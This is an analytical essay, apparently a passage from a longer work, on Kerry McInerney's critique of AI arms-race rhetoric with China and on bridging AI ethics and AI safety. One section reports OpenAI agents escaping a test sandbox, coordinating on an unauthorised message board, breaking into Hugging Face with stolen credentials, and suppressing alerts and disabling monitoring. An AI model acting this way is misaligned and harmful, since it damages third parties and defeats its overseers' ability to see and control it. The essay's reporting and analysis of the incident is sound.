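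A speaker's motives don't tell us whether a warning is true. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he is as worried as any chief executive. McInerney's objection to corporate power doesn't require the warnings to be insincere, because a company could believe its own warnings and still have too much power. *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney*, the Machine Ethics page for a podcast interview, gives the subtitle of their book *Reprogram* as "Why Big Tech is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It".

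### The Hugging Face break-in

Bender and Hanna dismissed "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, did go rogue, though they were far from all-powerful. They escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

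Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get past a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so the damage was modest.

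McInerney uses "negative hype" for the claim that artificial general intelligence will end the world. The break-in, in which AI agents broke into another company for the sake of a test result, can't settle whether that claim is true, but it makes it much harder to class loss of control as a speculative harm rather than a real one. Safety researchers had long argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire access and resources. Anyone predicting extinction also has to show that future systems could resist every attempt to stop them, and that their goals would lead them to kill people. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot", which is easier to defend than the investigator's further claim that it "might be the last one we get".

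The incident also poses a problem for Richards and colleagues, who argued that an AI catastrophe would have to pass several "checkpoints", such as full automation of the economy, at which people could notice the danger and step in. These checkpoints are of little use if nobody is watching them, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Boone adds that the company disclosed in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

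California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

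Bonta brought this case under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, without needing a theory of superintelligence. The same laws could apply just as well to a company that lied about its hiring software. A danger that AI safety researchers predicted has led to a dispute about what a company owed the public, which is closer to the usual concerns of AI ethics.

It also does not address McInerney's complaint about corporate power. OpenAI chose to run the tests, and it asked outside investigators to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Better-behaved agents would have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still decide what to build, which outsiders to let in and how much to tell everyone else.

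## The AI arms race and proposals to bring the two sides together

American AI companies have often responded to calls to slow down by saying that China won't. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building artificial general intelligence before authoritarian states do, according to the paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025). OpenAI has also used this reasoning against rules on copyrighted material, saying they would damage America's prospects. McInerney's research comes closest to AI safety when it deals with talk of an AI race with China.

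### Yellow Techno-Peril

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), published in *Big Data & Society*, McInerney uses theories from Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to interpret the rhetoric of an AI arms race. This interpretive method can identify a pattern of thought and trace its history, but it can't show how common the pattern is.

McInerney argues that arms-race rhetoric relies on political scientist Samuel Huntington's "Clash of Civilizations", the idea that the deepest conflicts are between cultures. If China and the United States are naturally opposed, cooperation looks hopeless before anyone tries it. She also argues that the rhetoric revives older racist ideas. The "Yellow Peril" is the Western fear that Asian people will overrun or control the West, and "techno-Orientalism" imagines Asia as technologically advanced but less than human. Her own term, "Yellow Techno-Peril", describes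 how such fears reappear in talk about Chinese AI.

She had worked out much of this in an earlier essay on "AI nationalism" for the AI Now Institute. One of her main examples is a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American government body. The commissioners wrote that the United States must win the AI competition with China, which they called "a values competition". McInerney's argument has three steps:

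1. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Westerners treated machines as proof of who was civilised, and used that proof to justify colonial rule. AI adds to the problem because people have also used ideas about intelligence to rank races.
2. Huntington held that political and economic conflicts are easier to resolve than civilisational ones, where the question is "what are you?" and nobody can change the answer. On this view, China threatens the West simply by existing.
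3. The Yellow Peril gives the fear its emotional force. Under imperial capitalism, Asian labourers were supposedly machine-like, insensitive and suited to routine work. McInerney hears an echo of this when people describe China as a "human factory".

The second step best explains how the rhetoric closes off cooperation. Diplomats can ask the Chinese government to stop doing something and offer something in return, but they have nothing to negotiate if the quarrel is about what China is. This language is still in use. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, told analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, adds that many people also see the contest as one over the future of human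 progress, which the Chinese must lose.

Zero-sum talk about a rival doesn't need racism to explain it. Americans talked about the Soviet Union in much the same way, and the Yellow Peril had little to do with that. Some of McInerney's examples fit ordinary rivalry just as well. She quotes a 2017 Pentagon report that warned against giving China access to the same technologies as the United States, and the warning would read much the same if it named Russia instead. She is more persuasive about what race adds. A fear of Asian people can extend to anyone of Asian descent, wherever they live, and it could easily outlast a change of government in Beijing.

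### Why safety researchers oppose racing

McInerney also relies in the essay on a safety argument from *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies long-term risks from AI at Cambridge. By her account, they warn that a "winner takes all mentality" could encourage unsafe development, deepen mistrust between rivals, and even lead to cyberattacks or attacks on AI personnel. McInerney accepts these dangers and adds that nobody can understand the race without looking at racism and imperialism. Cave, later her co-editor, was among those who commented on the essay.

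The safety argument works even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Suppose two laboratories would each like six months to test a new model. If only one does the tests, the other releases its model first. Each therefore has a reason to cut its testing short, although both would be better off if both tested. An agreement could solve this, but only if each side could check on the other and thought it might keep its word. Racist suspicion makes that trust harder to build, so McInerney's argument helps explain why the safety problem is hard to solve.

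More recent writers describe greater dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether during an arms race. It says policymakers are less familiar with this danger than with the others. Another danger is that automated warfare will make international crises harder to manage.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what happened in Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. A country that was falling behind often undid good safety work by starting a conflict rather than letting its rival lock in its own values. People playing the Chinese government tended to make safe AI a priority and were at least as careful as those playing the United States. The companies usually behaved worse than either government. These results suggest that people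 who think a race through don't automatically make China the reckless side, though they aren't evidence of what Beijing would really do.

In other cases, one set of reasons can apply without the other. A race between the United States and France would worry a safety researcher just as much, but it would not involve Yellow Techno-Peril. If Washington and Beijing signed a treaty on testing AI but both kept using AI against migrants and minorities, a safety researcher could reasonably call the treaty a triumph. McInerney, who asks in the essay how AI helps states police their borders, would still have most of her complaints.

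### The case for competing with China

Many powerful people think the race is real. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Joe Biden's officials also seem to have believed in the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account of private conversations in which they weighed every move by whether it would stop China from winning.

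It would also matter who won, because a government that persecutes the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, could do so more thoroughly with better AI. It isn't racist to worry about this, and McInerney doesn't say it is. She says in the essay that she isn't defending the Chinese state's AI policies, refers to its "violent persecution of Uyghurs", and calls concern about its use of AI for surveillance and repression "urgent and necessary". She asks critics to stop treating the Chinese government, the Chinese people and Chinese civilisation as one thing.

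That is a fair request, but most supporters of competition could agree to it without changing their policies. Someone can favour limits on selling advanced chips to China without holding any theory of civilisations. Showing that some of the rhetoric is racist therefore doesn't settle whether the United States should compete with China over AI.

A more damaging reply is that there may not be much of a race with China to win. *The three main doctrines* also quotes an analysis arguing that the US–China race began as a fiction told almost entirely in the West, and that the real race is among mostly American companies. Many who promote the story stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. *Against racing to AGI* likewise denies that a race to artificial general intelligence is already under way. "Fiction" is probably too strong, given what Biden's officials reportedly said in private.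 Once one government plans around a race, its rival has good reason to compete.

The claim about who gains from talk of an arms race is easier to defend. The AI Now Institute's work on China in global tech discourse describes how such talk helps large technology companies justify their expansion and resist calls for restraint. This gives AI ethics and AI safety researchers a common problem, whatever their views on race or extinction, because a company can cite competition with China to oppose both copyright rules and safety tests.

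### Schism, false binary or shared problems

Some people in AI ethics don't want to work with the safety side, even when both oppose the AI arms race. In July 2023 Emily Bender published a post called *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. The title is right about the history, because a schism is a split in something that used to be whole, and these two fields grew up separately. Separate origins wouldn't stop them from cooperating now, but Bender has other objections. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) cites the post as an example of critics who see nothing of value in the safety side's concerns. It also quotes the post's explanation that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

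Bender has not softened since. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode from May, Bender and Hanna (2026) ridicule a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on AI's existential threat. Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, warns progressives against allying with effective altruists, whose movement has shaped much of AI safety. Maréchal says the two groups may both dislike the technology industry's right wing, but it is a fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Maréchal adds that effective altruists are pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gives people in Washington a motive to overlook their differences.

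Still, the full title of Sanders's event included "the Need for International Cooperation", and two of the speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were Chinese. Anyone who wants an alternative to the arms race might have welcomed this. Bender objected that a treaty would have governments making promises about what private companies do, but governments already make such promises. The Montreal Protocol, for example, led them to restrict the chemicals that companies could produce. Bender also described AI agents as text generators connected to other software so that they take "random actions", but the attack that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated against Hugging Face two months later was not random.

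Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is simply wrong. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous and whether a global race exists, and their answers don't fall neatly into two sets. Bristow and colleagues worry that the picture could make itself true. When opinions come in fixed packages, people stereotype their opponents, and anyone with a mixture of views becomes harder to hear. They suggest five remedies:

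- Institutions can give different teams responsibility for different risks.
- People from many disciplines can work on joint policy proposals or open letters.
- Researchers can test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi later did with their experiments on distraction.
- Individuals can act as "surprising validators" by saying so when the other side is right, or when their own side is wrong.
- Public assemblies and similar processes can give more people a say in how AI behaves.

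Testing claims seems the most promising of these, because it can change what people believe as well as how they talk to each other. Separate teams would help less than it seems, since they would still compete for one budget. The phrase "false binary" also slightly understates the disagreement. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that a root difference is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. More civil discussion won't resolve this, because one side expects such an escape to become possible eventually and the other considers the risk negligible for the foreseeable future.

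Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide. People can attack the other side, ignore it, share conferences with it while talking past it, or practise "critical bridging", which means stating the disagreements openly and cooperating where possible. Bridging could connect communities, worldviews or problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some disagreements will remain and focus on problems that both fields could work on anyway.

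The March 2026 version of their study covers 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. After exploring the vocabulary and topics by computer, they drew up lists of 60 types of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, along with 79 and 70 types of remedy. One of them then read each title and abstract and assigned up to three categories, once from the paper's own field and once from both fields' lists. When an ethics paper fitted a safety category, or the reverse, they counted it as a sign of overlap. They highlight seven shared areas of risk and at least five of remedies. The two fields often want different things from the same research:

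| Shared problem | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explain decisions so that people can hold someone accountable | Understand the model so that it doesn't fail |
| Poor benchmarks | Check that outcomes are fair | Measure misuse, weak robustness and loss of control |
| Weak governance | Establish who is liable | Keep systems reliable throughout their use |
| Changing data | See whether a system stays fair | See whether it still works |

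Safety papers have also become more similar to ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose alike. They recommend debates between the fields, joint tests of AI systems and jointly designed standards, and raise the possibility of shared doctoral programmes.

The overlaps are plausible, but one person assigned the categories from abstracts alone, so the exact counts may be inaccurate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, and a newer strand of "sociotechnical" safety research that already draws on social science. They don't examine funding, lobbying or geopolitics, which they concede may be the main causes of the hostility. Both fields treat poor international coordination as a risk, but because the study leaves out geopolitics, it can't show whether they could agree on what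 to do about China. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also admit that confrontation may sometimes be more useful than compromise, if compromise would only make companies look respectable.

Roytburg and Miller would start with how the researchers work. Only 9.5% of the papers in their study used keywords from both fields. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random, which is a real but not enormous gap. They warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between them. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of the concentration comes from having a few very well-connected authors rather than from the divide.

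They propose a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating different groups fairly. They also want joint conference tracks with reviewers from both fields, and research that combines the two fields' methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help an auditor find the source of a bias, while ethics researchers' experience of working with affected people could help decide whose values an AI system should follow.

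### Where McInerney stands

McInerney clearly sympathises with Bender. She and Drage interviewed Bender and Hanna in The Good Robot's *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, which introduces them as "AI ethics legends". According to a summary by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, Bender and Hanna see AI boosters and doomers as "flip sides of the same coin", which is close to McInerney's complaint about positive and negative hype.

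A friendly interview doesn't imply endorsement, though, and her own writing is less dismissive. She built on a safety argument from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and she asked her podcast guests how solidarity might transform the study of existential risk. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, her work on the arms race is closer to critical bridging than to confrontation.

McInerney and many AI safety researchers agree that the United States and China should not race each other on AI, but that agreement need not lead them to work together. She closes *Yellow Techno-Peril* with recommendations to policymakers, journalists and media organisations on how to avoid racist rhetoric, and closes the essay with questions for people who study AI and nationalism. Neither ending offers a plan for joint research with the safety community, though she doesn't say in the essay that the divide is permanent.

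There is better evidence of cooperation at Cambridge. In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. McInerney's own project with Haydn Belfield also connected the two sides, since it spanned a programme on justice and one on AI's future, but it is little evidence of how far she thinks the two fields as a whole should merge.

Her argument about race would also be a good subject for a joint experiment. Researchers could ask some Americans whether they would trust an AI safety agreement with China, and ask other Americans about the same agreement with an equally powerful and repressive state outside Asia. A large difference in trust would support McInerney's claim that race adds something to ordinary rivalry, and safety researchers would learn of an obstacle to the agreements they want.
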